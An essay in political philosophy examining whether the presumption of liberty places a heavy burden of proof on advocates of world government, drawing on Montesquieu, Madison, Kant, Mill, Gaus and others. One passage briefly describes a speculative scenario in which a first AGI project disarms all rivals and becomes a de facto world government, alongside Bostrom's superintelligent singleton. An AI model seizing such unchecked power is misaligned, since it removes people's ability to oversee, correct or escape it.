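# The presumption in favour of liberty and the danger of a repressive world government

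## The argument and its terms

A world government is a single political authority with binding, enforceable power over all of humanity. None has ever existed. People have proposed one since ancient times, often as a cure for war. Since at least 1795, when Immanuel Kant warned of a "soulless despotism", critics have feared that it would become a tyranny.

One form of that criticism begins with the presumption of liberty, the rule that people are free to act unless someone shows sufficient reason to stop them. Many liberals and libertarians accept this rule within a single country. If it also holds for the world as a whole, it supports the following argument:

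1. Anyone who wants to restrict liberty must justify the restriction.
2. A world government could restrict liberty more widely than any state can.
3. Its errors would be harder to escape or reverse than a state's errors.
4. So the advocates of a world government bear a heavy burden of proof, though one that they could meet.

Premise 1 creates the burden of proof, a duty to give reasons, and premises 2 and 3 make that burden heavy. The conclusion is fairly modest, since a world government might still be worth having and the argument doesn't imply that existing states treat their people well.

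Under premise 1, as the encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* (libertarianism.org) explains, a person may perform any feasible act without first proving that there is no good reason against it. Anyone who objects must show sufficient cause, which can be a rule that prohibits the act or a high enough probability that it would significantly harm someone else. John Stuart Mill likewise put the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996). Philosophers disagree about what justifies the presumption, and some reject it. A critic writing for Liberty Fund (2018) doubts that any society treats liberty in general as the default. The critic argues that some societies attach strong presumptions to particular liberties but often violate even these, as when American authorities routinely confiscate property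 and leave the owners to prove that they owe no tax. If the critic is right, the strength of the case against a world government depends on how much it would threaten specific liberties, such as speech or movement.

The step from premise 1 to the conclusion faces a further difficulty. States already restrict liberty, so a world government that only took over some of their powers would move restrictions from one authority to another without adding any. It might also remove some. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who opposes world government in the Cato Institute's *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, grants that a world government could remove the barriers to migration that states now enforce. Somin doubts that it would, because many governments tolerate or impose barriers to movement inside their own borders.

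Premise 2 is about how many people a government can control. A small dictatorship can control its subjects as tightly as any world government could, but it cannot control everyone. A world government with few powers might interfere less in daily life than most states do now, and its defenders will say that a constitution can keep its powers limited. Somin replies that central power has tended to grow in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia, especially in a crisis.

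Premise 3 covers two kinds of protection, exit and reversal. Exit means leaving a state's jurisdiction. It protects the person who leaves and puts pressure on the ruler, who loses a taxpayer or a worker. Reversal means changing the government itself, and it can start at home, through an election or a revolt, or abroad. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer Western societies helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world government would remove exit and foreign help but leave elections and revolts possible, at least at first. This would make its errors harder to correct. Lock-in, in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time, would require further assumptions, for instance about surveillance or about how a regime picks its next leaders.

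### World government and its neighbours

Catherine Lu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), describes world government as the idea of all humankind united under one political authority. The political theorist Richard Falk, whom Lu cites, sets a more demanding minimum, which includes compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law, the disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership. The eighteenth-century radical Anacharsis Cloots proposed a world government in the fullest sense, a universal republic that would replace all sovereign states.

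An authority counts as a world government if it can enforce its decisions everywhere, even if no treaty created it and nobody calls it a world government. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches how the first project to build AGI (AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work) might become one in practice. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans), the project could disarm every other military power and stop rivals from catching up. Forethought presents this scenario as speculative.

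A world federation is a world government with only listed powers, while its member states keep the rest. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into one. Their federation would have controlled armaments, and states would have submitted their disputes to institutions able to enforce a judgment.

Global governance is looser than world government. It consists of rules and bodies that coordinate states without a common sovereign above them, and much of it already exists. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, states agreed to curb the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, without a world police force to enforce the agreement. The argument from liberty applies only weakly to such arrangements, since states can usually stay out or withdraw. Somin still worries about the stronger forms. In the Cato Institute article, he suggests that a powerful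 global body that isn't called a government might be a greater threat than one that is, because voters would be slower to notice the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the broader term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government can be a singleton, but one that ruled the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A superintelligent machine would also be a singleton if it were so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans, even if it did little more than guarantee security and its subjects hardly noticed it. Premise 3 depends on the absence of rivals, and a singleton has none, whether or not it is a government.

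### Three different claims about repression

Opponents of world government make at least three claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the others:

- A world government would probably be repressive.
- A world government might be repressive, and if it were, nobody could escape it.
- A world government would be wrong even if it were benign.

The claim that a world government would probably be repressive is a forecast. The liberal philosopher John Rawls made a version of it when he wrote that he expected such a government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. Anyone who defends the forecast has to explain why no constitution would prevent repression, and a convincing design for a stable world democracy would count heavily against it.

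The claim about a possible and inescapable tyranny can hold even under such a design. Somin, who holds this view, puts the probability of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation at far below 50 percent, but he thinks the outcome so catastrophic that even a small risk should make people hesitate. Small risks also accumulate. If a world democracy has a constant chance *r* of collapsing into dictatorship each year, the probability that it will collapse within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, the probability over a century is about 63 percent. (Somin's Cato Institute article gives 37 percent, which is the chance that the democracy survives.) At a tenth of a percent a year, it is under 10 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure, and over a long enough period even a small annual risk makes collapse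 probable. Somin concedes that this reasoning "cuts both ways", since the disasters that a world government might prevent also tend to have low probabilities and terrible consequences.

Some people object in principle to even a benign world government, but for different reasons. On the republican conception of liberty, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has revived, to be unfree is to be subject to someone else's arbitrary power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberalism explains that, on this view, the mere possibility of arbitrary interference limits liberty. A kindly world dictator who never interfered with anyone would therefore still leave everyone unfree. This objection would not apply to a world republic that its citizens really controlled, but one from the political theorist Michael Walzer would. He argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive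 only with a degree of separation that a global state would not allow.

The numbered argument relies only on the claim that a world government could become an inescapable tyranny. Critics who show that such a government would *probably* be decent therefore do not refute that claim.

"Repressive" also covers a range of regimes. Kant defines despotism as rule in which the ruler both makes and executes the law and treats the public will as a private one. The term describes how power is arranged, so a gentle ruler can be a despot. Authoritarian rulers suppress opposition and protect their hold on office, but they may leave family life, religion and business largely alone unless someone there threatens them. Totalitarian rulers try to control nearly all of public and private life. Somin counts the recent governments of Russia, Turkey and Venezuela as authoritarian, and the fascist and communist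 movements that took power in early twentieth-century Germany, Italy and Russia as totalitarian. An estimate of risk means little unless it is clear which kind of rule it covers. Somin's 1 percent a year is an illustrative figure for dictatorship of any sort, whereas his "far less than 50 percent" covers only totalitarianism.

### How a rebuttable presumption works

A rebuttable presumption is a default that stands until evidence of a stated strength overturns it. The nineteenth-century rhetorician Richard Whately, quoted in *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022), described a presumption as a supposition that "must stand good until some sufficient reason is adduced against it". The most familiar example is the presumption of innocence. *Liberty, Presumption of* calls it a twin of the presumption of liberty, but a critic writing for Liberty Fund doubts that the comparison does much to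 show that liberty is the default.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main international treaty on civil and political rights, says in its General Comment 32 that the prosecution in a criminal trial must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt and that the accused has the benefit of any doubt. This presumption of innocence is a rule about who must prove the case rather than an estimate of how likely guilt is, so a court can apply it even if it convicts most of the defendants it tries. In the same way, a person can presume liberty and still think that a world government would most likely turn out well.

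The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. One of the claimants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) was Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and sought disability benefits for black lung disease. An administrative judge found the evidence on each side equally persuasive and ruled for Ondecko under a Labor Department rule that gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court rejected the rule because federal law put the burden on the party seeking an award. If the argument from liberty is sound, the advocates of a world government bear the same burden. Once they have made a plausible case, their opponents may have to offer evidence of their own, but the opponents still win a tie.

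In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal case, proof beyond reasonable doubt puts almost all of that risk on society. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies in between, and the Court chose it for this case, in which Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The justices thought the loss of liberty too grave for the lowest standard. They did not demand the highest, mainly because doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to correct a mistaken confinement, and because psychiatrists can rarely be certain that someone will be dangerous.

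Those two reasons support opposite conclusions about how strict the standard of proof should be for world government. If premise 3 is true, a mistake would be hard to correct, which favours a stricter standard than the one applied in Addington's case. But the advocates' case consists largely of predictions about wars and other disasters, which nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt. Requiring such proof would make the presumption irrebuttable in practice. A heavy but dischargeable burden is therefore a strict one that stops short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

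The standard of proof for creating a world government depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *A* be the harm of creating one when that is the wrong choice, and *B* the harm of refusing one when creating it would have been right. If *c* is the chance that creating it is right, then creating it has an expected harm of (1 − *c*) × *A*, and refusing it has an expected harm of *c* × *B*. Creation does less expected harm only if *c* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, as in a dispute over money. When wrongful creation is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, the threshold is 90 percent. Someone who fears permanent tyranny will give *A* a very high value, and someone who thinks the alternative is human extinction will do the same for *B*, so the two may disagree about the standard of proof before they look at any evidence.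 Libertarians who regard liberty as a right, not as one good to weigh against others, may reject the calculation altogether.

The legal model also fits imperfectly because an acquittal ends a trial, whereas a refusal to create a world government leaves the question open. The dangers that prompted the proposal continue, and there is no judge to declare that its advocates have met their burden of proof.

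### The tyranny objection among the others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on world government gives three standard objections, that such a government is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Critics who call it infeasible usually argue that states guard their sovereignty too jealously to give it up. Those who call it undesirable raise the tyranny objection, Walzer's worry about cultures, or the older complaint that laws lose their force when the lawmaker is too far away. Others call it unnecessary because states can solve their common problems by agreement. Somin argues, for example, that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases and could cut their emissions sharply by agreeing among themselves.

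The danger of tyranny hardly matters if a world government is impossible, and Somin himself thinks one very unlikely in the near future. To meet the burden of proof, advocates must show that a world government is necessary. Showing that it would prevent nuclear war is not enough if a treaty would prevent the same war with less loss of liberty. Advocates must also consider the many possible arrangements that fall between today's system of separate states and an all-powerful centre. The philosopher Debra Satz lists several, including international federalism and a global separation of powers, and regards a choice between only the two extremes as a false dilemma.

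## Universal monarchy and the size of states, 1748 to 1797

Kant's warning of a "soulless despotism" was about what eighteenth-century writers called universal monarchy, though such a power did not need a monarch. Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), cites the historian Franz Bosbach, who defines universal monarchy as a supreme power in Europe that could intervene by force in the affairs of every state. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld notes in *Defending the Plurality of States* (2006) that older discussions often referred to the aims of the Habsburg emperor Charles V and of Louis XIV of France. The fear of universal monarchy drew support from the theory that a very large state could not be free.

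### Montesquieu and Gibbon on large empires

Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that a republic is naturally small, a monarchy moderate in size, and a despotism large. In a small republic, citizens can see and understand the public interest, and abuses do not spread far. In a large one, some people acquire great fortunes and offices and begin to think they can rise by oppressing everyone else. In a monarchy that grows too large, nobles may stop obeying a king who is too slow and too distant to punish them.

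Montesquieu thought that only a despot could hold a large empire together. Orders take a long time to arrive, so the ruler must decide quickly. Distant governors neglect their duties unless they are afraid. Unforeseen events multiply as the territory grows, so the law has to keep changing, which is easiest when one person makes it.

Montesquieu also thought that neighbours kept governments lawful. Mountains and rivers had divided Europe into states of moderate size, and any state that abandoned the rule of law would decay and fall prey to the others. Elsewhere in *Spirit of the Laws* he wrote that republics in particular need something to fear. Fear of the Persians had supported the laws of Greece, and Rome and Carthage had strengthened each other. He contrasted Europe with Asia, whose large plains he thought suited to great empires and whose people he accused of a "servile spirit". This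 was prejudice, but his points about slow orders and dangerous neighbours don't depend on it.

Montesquieu's remedy for the problem of size was the confederate republic, in which several small states agree to form a larger one. He argued that small republics fall to foreign armies and large ones are ruined from within. A confederation could combine the internal advantages of a small republic with the strength of a monarchy, and it could grow by admitting new members. His examples were Holland, Germany and the Swiss cantons. But he recommended the arrangement mainly for defence, and a confederation of the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

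In *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), the historian Edward Gibbon wrote of Romans whom the emperor had condemned to exile on a barren island or the frozen Danube: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." Land and sea surrounded them, and they could not hope to cross either without being caught and returned. The blog post *Edward Gibbon on the Snowden Affair* (2013) quotes a passage in which Gibbon described a tyrant in modern Europe as more restrained, by the example of other rulers, the fear of their censure, the advice of allies and the threat from enemies. The tyrant's victim could also find refuge in another country. These are the two kinds of outside protection in premise 3, foreign pressure and exit.

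Gibbon judged that the human race had been happiest between 96 and 180, when Rome had a run of good emperors with absolute power, so he did not think that a vast empire always oppressed its subjects. But it troubled him that so much depended on one person's character. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, an essay within the same history, he remarked that the happiness of a hundred million people had depended on one or two men, who might be children. The Europe of his own day had twelve kingdoms, three substantial republics and many smaller states, so one state could have a capable ruler while others had feeble ones.

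Suppose that any ruler has a one in four chance of being terrible. Under a single empire, everyone has a terrible ruler a quarter of the time. With ten states of equal population whose rulers are good or bad independently of one another, the chance that all ten rulers are terrible at once is less than one in a million, but on average a quarter of people still live under a terrible ruler. Division therefore helps only if people can flee to the better states, or if the better states influence the worse.

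### Madison's reply, and its limit

The Americans who drafted a federal constitution in 1787 proposed a republic much larger than Montesquieu's theory allowed. In *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay published that November, James Madison argued that the republic's size would make it safer.

Madison worried about factions, which he defined as groups united by a passion or interest hostile to other people's rights or to the good of the community. A government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, so it has to control the effects. The majority can outvote a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous because it can oppress people through ordinary legal procedures.

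In a small society there are few distinct interests, so one of them will often command a majority, and its members live close enough to act together. Madison proposed to "extend the sphere" because a majority in a larger society is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and if it does, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength. A campaign to abolish debts might prevail in one American state but would be less likely to prevail across the Union. A religious sect that dominated one region would meet rival sects in the others.

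If this were the only consideration, a world government would be safer still. No religion, language or nation has a majority of humankind, so a world parliament would contain more minorities and need broader coalitions than any national one.

Madison thought the argument held only up to a certain size. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter he began four weeks before the essay appeared, he wrote that the doctrine "can only hold within a sphere of a mean extent". In too large a society, people cannot easily combine to defend themselves against the officials who govern them. Size therefore makes it harder for a majority to oppress a minority and easier for rulers to oppress everyone. Madison left this limit out of the published essay, where he warned only that a representative with too many electors would know too little about their local circumstances.

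Madison returned to the danger in 1791 in *Consolidation*, where he considered what would happen if the American states merged into a single government. One legislature could not manage every local matter, so it would hand many of them to the president, whose office might grow into a monarchy. The people, scattered over a huge territory and without state governments to express their views, could not act together. The result would be "a universal silence and insensibility", which would leave the government to do as it chose.

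Madison's reply to Montesquieu is therefore a better argument for a world federation than for a unitary world state, because member states would give people a means of organising against the centre. The reply does not show that even a federation would be safe at that scale, since Madison was writing about one country and never said what size would be too large.

### Cloots's republic of individuals

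Madison also told Jefferson that the Constitutional Convention had rejected a mere confederation of sovereign states because the states would not obey federal law voluntarily, and forcing them to would look more like civil war than government. The new government therefore had to act directly on individuals. Anacharsis Cloots reached a similar conclusion about a government for all humanity.

Cloots was a Prussian baron of Dutch parentage who inherited a fortune, moved to Paris and gave up his title. In June 1790 he led 36 foreigners into the French National Assembly to ask to take part in celebrating the first anniversary of the Revolution. He began to sign his works "Speaker of the Human Race", and in 1792 he won election to the National Convention. Kleingeld reconstructs the case he made in three works between 1791 and 1793.

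Cloots began from the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen (1789), which he took to apply to all human beings in all climates. Social contract theorists hold that people need a common authority because nobody's rights are secure without one. But when humanity is divided into many states, the states themselves have no common authority. They threaten one another with war, pay for armies and put up barriers to trade, so their citizens' rights remain insecure. Cloots concluded that, by the theorists' own reasoning, there should be only one state.

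He thought a federation would not solve the problem, because nobody could make sovereign members obey, and members that gave up their sovereignty would no longer be states. He wanted a single elected assembly for the whole world, with no political level between it and the individual. His republic would have ended slavery and colonial rule, although he apparently meant to give the vote only to men.

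Cloots complained that nobody had thought to ask why there was more than one state. His question shifts the burden of proof to the defenders of separate states, who would have to justify the wars and barriers that separation brings. He also appealed to liberty, so a presumption in its favour refutes him only if combined with a claim that a single world state threatens liberty more than separate states do. He had no reply to Gibbon's point about refuge or to Madison's about controlling a distant government.

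Cloots's methods also counted against his universal republic. He supported the revolutionary wars and wanted France to absorb Belgium after conquering it, as a step towards that republic. The peoples France claimed to be liberating did not welcome its armies. Cloots said that despotism had impaired their judgement, and that France would have to free them against their will and educate them afterwards. As the revolutionaries grew suspicious of foreigners, they turned on him as well. A court convicted him because of his Prussian origin and his cosmopolitanism, and he was guillotined in March 1794.

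Kleingeld uses an imaginary case against Cloots. Some people living without a government establish state X, while others prefer to stay out and later establish state Y. If X then forces Y into a union, it overrides a system of self-government that the people of Y have already built. Cloots missed this because he pictured all of humanity leaving the state of nature at once, by one decision. The objection is strongest for democracies. Kleingeld admits that real states emerged independently only to a small degree, and that many have never let their people govern themselves. The objection also doesn't rule out a world republic that every people chose to join.

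### Kant's definition of despotism

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant classified states by who holds supreme power (one person, a few or everyone) and by how they govern. Republican government separates the making of law from its execution, while despotism combines them. The two classifications are distinct, so a monarchy can be republican and a democracy can be despotic.

Separating the two powers matters because a ruler who holds both can change or ignore a law whenever it is inconvenient. The subjects then depend on the ruler's private will, even if the published laws are good. According to Kant, democracy "in the strict sense of the word" has this defect because the whole people both legislates and executes. It can decide against one person who disagrees and still call the decision everyone's. Ancient Athens, where the citizens could vote to banish one of their number, is an example.

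Interpreters disagree about how much democracy Kant meant to condemn. Luigi Caranti thinks Kant's criticism also covers representative democracy, because voters may pursue private interests when they make law. Fang thinks it covers only democracies without a separation of powers. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), after all, Kant called rule by one person the form most likely to lead to despotism. Fang reconciles this claim with Kant's earlier criticism of democracy by distinguishing despotism that has no settled public law from despotism whose public law rests on private interests rather than on terms everyone could rationally agree to.

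On either reading, elections alone would not prevent a world government from being despotic. A world parliament that also ran the police and decided individual cases would be despotic in Kant's sense, even if it were fairly elected.

### Three passages on a world state

Kant wrote about a world state several times in the 1790s, and his remarks are not obviously consistent. Scholars cite them by volume and page number in the standard German edition.

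In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant argued that constant war must eventually drive states to accept a common constitution, much as violence drives individuals to accept a state (8:310). But he allowed that universal peace under a single head might be even more dangerous to freedom than war, because it might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once with states that grew too large. In that case, states should form a federation under laws they had agreed on, without a common ruler.

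In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:367), Kant wrote that separate states, even with the risk of war between them, are better than "the fusion of them by one power overgrowing the rest". He argued that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a soulless despotism destroys "the seed of good" and finally decays into anarchy. But ten pages earlier he had written that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing "state of peoples" that would in the end include everyone on earth. Because states do not want this, he settled for a voluntary league as a substitute.

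In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:350), Kant held that the rights of states remain provisional until a universal union secures them. He again called this union a state of peoples, but thought it would be too large to govern effectively. For the time being, he proposed a congress where states could bring their disputes for arbitration.

In 1795 Kant expected the despotism to collapse, and in 1797 he worried that the government would be too weak. He did not predict a permanent tyranny in any of these passages, so people who fear lock-in need a different argument.

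### What Kant objected to

Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant objected only to forcing states into a union. Individuals without a state have no legal order to lose, so forcing them into a state is an improvement, even if its ruler is a despot. States already have laws of their own and so, in Kant's phrase, have "outgrown the coercion of others". Forcing them into a union would violate their citizens' right to govern themselves. This holds even for the subjects of a dictator, because they may want to be rid of him without wanting the union their liberators have in mind.

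On this reading, "universal monarchy" means an empire that absorbs its neighbours, and Kant's ideal was still a world federation with power to enforce its laws. States would join it willingly once a voluntary league had reduced war and their peoples had come to agree on basic principles. Kleingeld denies that Kant thought such a federation more likely to be despotic than its member states. According to Fang, Arthur Ripstein, in *Kant and the Law of War* (2021), also thinks the warning is about how the power expands, and reads it as a rejection of colonialism.

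Fang replies that a violent origin does not make a state despotic. Kant thought that most states had begun in violence and that many could still reform. Fang asks why Kant expected reform in a single state but not in a world state.

Rivalry between states is one check on despotism. A ruler with rivals needs wealth to be strong, and Kant thought people produce wealth only if they are free to trade and start enterprises. That freedom also lets them educate themselves and press for reform. In 1786 Kant wrote that the danger of war was "still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". The ruler of a world state would not face this pressure.

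The other is public debate. Kant relied on a public able to recognise an unjust law and brave enough to oppose it openly, because he did not expect good character or a well-designed constitution to restrain rulers for long. People take part in such debate partly for honour and partly out of self-interest, and Fang argues that both motives weaken when decisions are remote and abstract. Fang cites Joshua McDonnell's 2020 review of research on municipalities, in which political participation falls as the community grows. Lively local politics would not make up for the loss, since in Kant's theory local authorities hold only the powers that the sovereign grants them. Madison had also predicted that the public would be silent, but he thought people would be unable to combine, whereas Fang expects them to lose interest.

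Kant's 1795 wording partly supports both sides. "One power overgrowing the rest" describes the kind of empire Kleingeld has in mind. But Kant's reason, that laws weaken as a government's range expands, would apply equally to a state that everyone had joined by choice. The 1793 passage is harder to reconcile with Kleingeld's reading. There the danger comes from universal peace under a single head, and Kant compares it to what happens in states that have grown too large. He does not say that the members' consent would remove the danger.

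Fang's reading also has difficulties. Fang concludes that even a voluntary and republican world state would be undesirable, yet Kant says at 8:357 that reason requires a state of peoples. Fang answers that Kant accepted the idea in theory and rejected it in practice. But Kant wrote the 1793 essay to attack this kind of reasoning, although the exception at 8:310 comes from the same essay.

Fang also has to assemble the argument about rivalry from remarks Kant made about existing states in 1784 and 1786. In the 1784 essay, Kant observed that a ruler who restricts civil freedom damages trade and so weakens the state against its rivals. But he also supported a federation with coercive laws in that essay, as Kleingeld points out, so he cannot then have thought the loss of rivalry decisive. In 1786 he added that lasting peace would be good for humanity only once its culture was complete, which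 limits the danger to one stage of history. However, Fang's argument gains support from the contrast Kant drew shortly after the warning of 1795 between the peace of a despotism, which weakens every force, and a peace that rests on lively competition.

Kleingeld better explains why Kant wanted the league to be voluntary, and Fang better explains Kant's remarks about size. The two accounts are compatible if Kant thought that nobody had a right to impose a world state and that one would also be dangerous in the conditions he knew. The difference matters for anyone who cites Kant against world government, as John Rawls later did. If Kleingeld is right, Kant offers no objection to a federation that its members join freely, whereas on Fang's account he supports premise 3 even then.

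### Which mechanisms have outlasted the eighteenth century

Montesquieu's argument assumed that orders travelled by horse and sailing ship. A modern government can reach any province in seconds, so it doesn't need a despot to make up for the distance. Kant's claim that laws weaken over a large territory is less convincing now for the same reason, and Fang accepts that technology can largely solve the problem of governing at a distance. This removes an objection to world government, but also a limit on tyranny, since there is less reason to expect a despotism to decay into anarchy if distance no longer weakens the despot's orders.

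Madison's safeguard depended partly on distance too. Scattered people with a common grievance could not easily find one another in 1787, but now they can, so an oppressive majority can organise more easily across a large territory. So can people who want to resist their rulers, unless the rulers control the means of communication. The other half of his argument, that a large population contains a variety of interests, does not depend on technology and still holds.

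Kant's argument about rivalry assumes that a state's strength comes from the commerce of free people. A ruler who can live off oil or other natural resources has less need of a free people, even with hostile neighbours. How strongly rivalry restrains rulers today is an empirical question, but a world government would have no foreign rivals to restrain it. Some competition could survive inside a world federation if its members had real control over their own laws and people could move from one member to another.

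The argument about public attention also still holds, because faster communication does not make people care about remote decisions. How much a world government would worsen the problem is less clear. One voter among a hundred million already has almost no influence on a national election, so an electorate of several billion may change that voter's motives very little. McDonnell's evidence concerns towns and cannot show what would happen at world scale.

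Gibbon's point about refuge depends least on the technology of his time. A fugitive needs another country that is willing to protect them and strong enough to refuse the ruler's demand for their return. Under a world government, a member state willing to shelter someone from the central government could do so only if the constitution or its own strength allowed it to refuse such a demand.

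## The presumption in favour of liberty, 1859 to 2026

Montesquieu, Madison and Kant asked how a very large state would behave. The presumption in favour of liberty settles who has to give reasons before any such forecast is made. Philosophers and lawyers since John Stuart Mill have defended it in several different ways. Most of them were considering what a person or a national government may do to an individual, so using the presumption against a world government requires further argument.

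### Mill and Feinberg on harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This rule, the harm principle, limits which reasons can justify coercion. Mill placed the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty" in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), an attack on the laws that put women under the authority of men. He said that people who want to restrict freedom, like someone who claims that the siege of Troy took place, must produce evidence before anyone need reply.

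Mill used two standards of proof. For an ordinary restraint that treats everyone alike, he asked only that the general good require it. He demanded the "strictest proof" from defenders of male authority, because they opposed freedom and also recommended unequal treatment, and he thought they should lose the argument unless they removed all doubt. By this reasoning, a world government that applied the same rules to everyone would need a weaker justification than one that gave a few great powers permanent privileges.

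Mill also thought that an old institution deserves a presumption in its favour if people adopted it after trying the alternatives. The rule of men over women failed this test, because it began by force and nobody had tried anything else. Most states also began by force, so on Mill's test their age is little reason to favour them. But nobody has tried a world government, so experience gives no reason to favour one either.

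The American philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted Mill's starting point in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. Other things being equal, he held, legislators should leave people free rather than impose a duty on them. He thought preventing harm to others was always a good reason for a criminal law, unless another method would work as well with no greater drawbacks. He added that the graver a harm is, the less probable it has to be before the law may forbid conduct that threatens it. Someone who fears a war that would kill billions, or a global tyranny, can therefore appeal to Feinberg without showing that the feared outcome is likely.

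The Hungarian-born economist Anthony de Jasay objects, in *Liberalism, Loose or Strict* (2005), that "harm" is too elastic to protect anyone. Some later philosophers count a failure to help as a harm, and use Mill's principle to justify forcing the rich to support the poor. On that reading, the principle would allow a world government very wide powers of taxation. Feinberg had tried to prevent this by defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests. The definition helps, but people who disagree about what the rich owe the poor will also disagree about which setbacks are wrongful.

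### Benn's pebbles and Gaus's public justification

The philosopher Stanley Benn gave the presumption its best-known illustration in *A Theory of Freedom* (1988). Alan sits on a public beach, splitting pebbles. Betty may ask out of curiosity what he is doing, but if she demands a justification, he owes her none, because he has done nothing that looks like a wrong. If Betty handcuffs him or takes away the pebbles, he can properly demand a justification from her. She cannot reply that he never justified splitting the pebbles, since his activity did not interfere with hers.

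Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, built a theory of government on this asymmetry. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberalism calls the result the Fundamental Liberal Principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who does something harmless owes nobody a justification.
2. A person who interferes with someone else does owe one.
3. Laws interfere with people, usually by threatening them with punishment.
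4. So whoever imposes a law owes a justification to each person subject to it.

Gaus then added a demanding account of justification, in which each person must have sufficient reason to accept the law given their own values and beliefs, which may differ greatly from their neighbours'. This is a version of public reason liberalism, the view that political power must be justifiable to all the reasonable people who live under it. But Gaus asked people to compare a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter, so they can have reason to accept a rule they think is far from ideal.

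In *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* (2024), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman attack the first step. They argue that Benn's story shows, at most, that a moral concern has a presumption in its favour when it is the only relevant one. Suppose, for example, that a teacher has ten sweets for ten children she knows nothing about. She needs a reason to give one child all ten, but not to give each child one. Few people would conclude from this that equality is the default throughout morality. Equality is the only concern in the example, just as Alan's freedom was the only thing at stake in Benn's.

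A defender of Benn can fairly answer that he had to isolate liberty to show that it matters at all, but this makes liberty only one consideration among others. The numbered argument requires a rule about who must give reasons when there are reasons on both sides, as there certainly are in questions about war or extinction.

Gaus also looked for support in psychology. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), he and Nichols reported experiments in which people learned a set of rules and then judged acts that the rules did not mention. People who had learned prohibitions tended to assume that everything else was allowed, while people who had learned permissions tended to assume that everything else was forbidden. Brennan and Freiman deny that the experiments show Gaus's intuitions to be nearly universal. The results seem to support Brennan and Freiman, because the participants' default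 depended on which kind of rule they had learned.

Brennan has nevertheless endorsed the presumption. In a 2016 essay, which the economist Donald Boudreaux quotes in his blog post *Quotation of the Day* (DBx 2021), Brennan wrote that "day-to-day morality is libertarian". People ordinarily live as they like without asking permission, and they expect anyone who stops them to explain why. This defence relies on many ordinary judgements, so it does not depend on Alan and Betty. It could also be revised if ordinary judgements about governments turn out to be different.

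### De Jasay's argument from proof

De Jasay thought that such appeals to moral judgement were a mistake, because opponents could always reply that they valued security or equality more than liberty. He wanted to derive the presumption from logic. In *Permission, Prohibition, Presumption* (2003), he imagined a country whose bill of rights lists a few billion permitted acts and leaves out a few trillion others. Jacqueline wants to do something that is not on the list and says that the omission was an oversight. Digby says that whatever is not on the list is forbidden, and one of them must bear the burden of proof.

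De Jasay gives the burden of proof to Digby. However many objections to her act Jacqueline refutes, someone can always raise another, so she can never show that the act is harmless. Digby needs only one good objection, and he can produce evidence for it. De Jasay concludes that it would be absurd to give the burden to the person who cannot meet it. Paul Meany of the Cato Institute repeats the argument in *Liberty Does Not Require Permission* (2026), where he compares proving an act harmless to proving that the Easter Bunny does not exist.

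The contrast between the two sides is weaker than de Jasay made it. His encyclopedia entry, *Liberty, Presumption of*, allows an objector to succeed by showing "enough probability" of significant harm. If Digby can rely on probability, Jacqueline could too. Regulators require drug companies to show that a new medicine is reasonably safe, and many do, even though they cannot prove that it will never hurt anyone. A society can therefore place the burden on the person who wants to act. Whether it should depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and deciding that requires the value judgements that de Jasay hoped to avoid.

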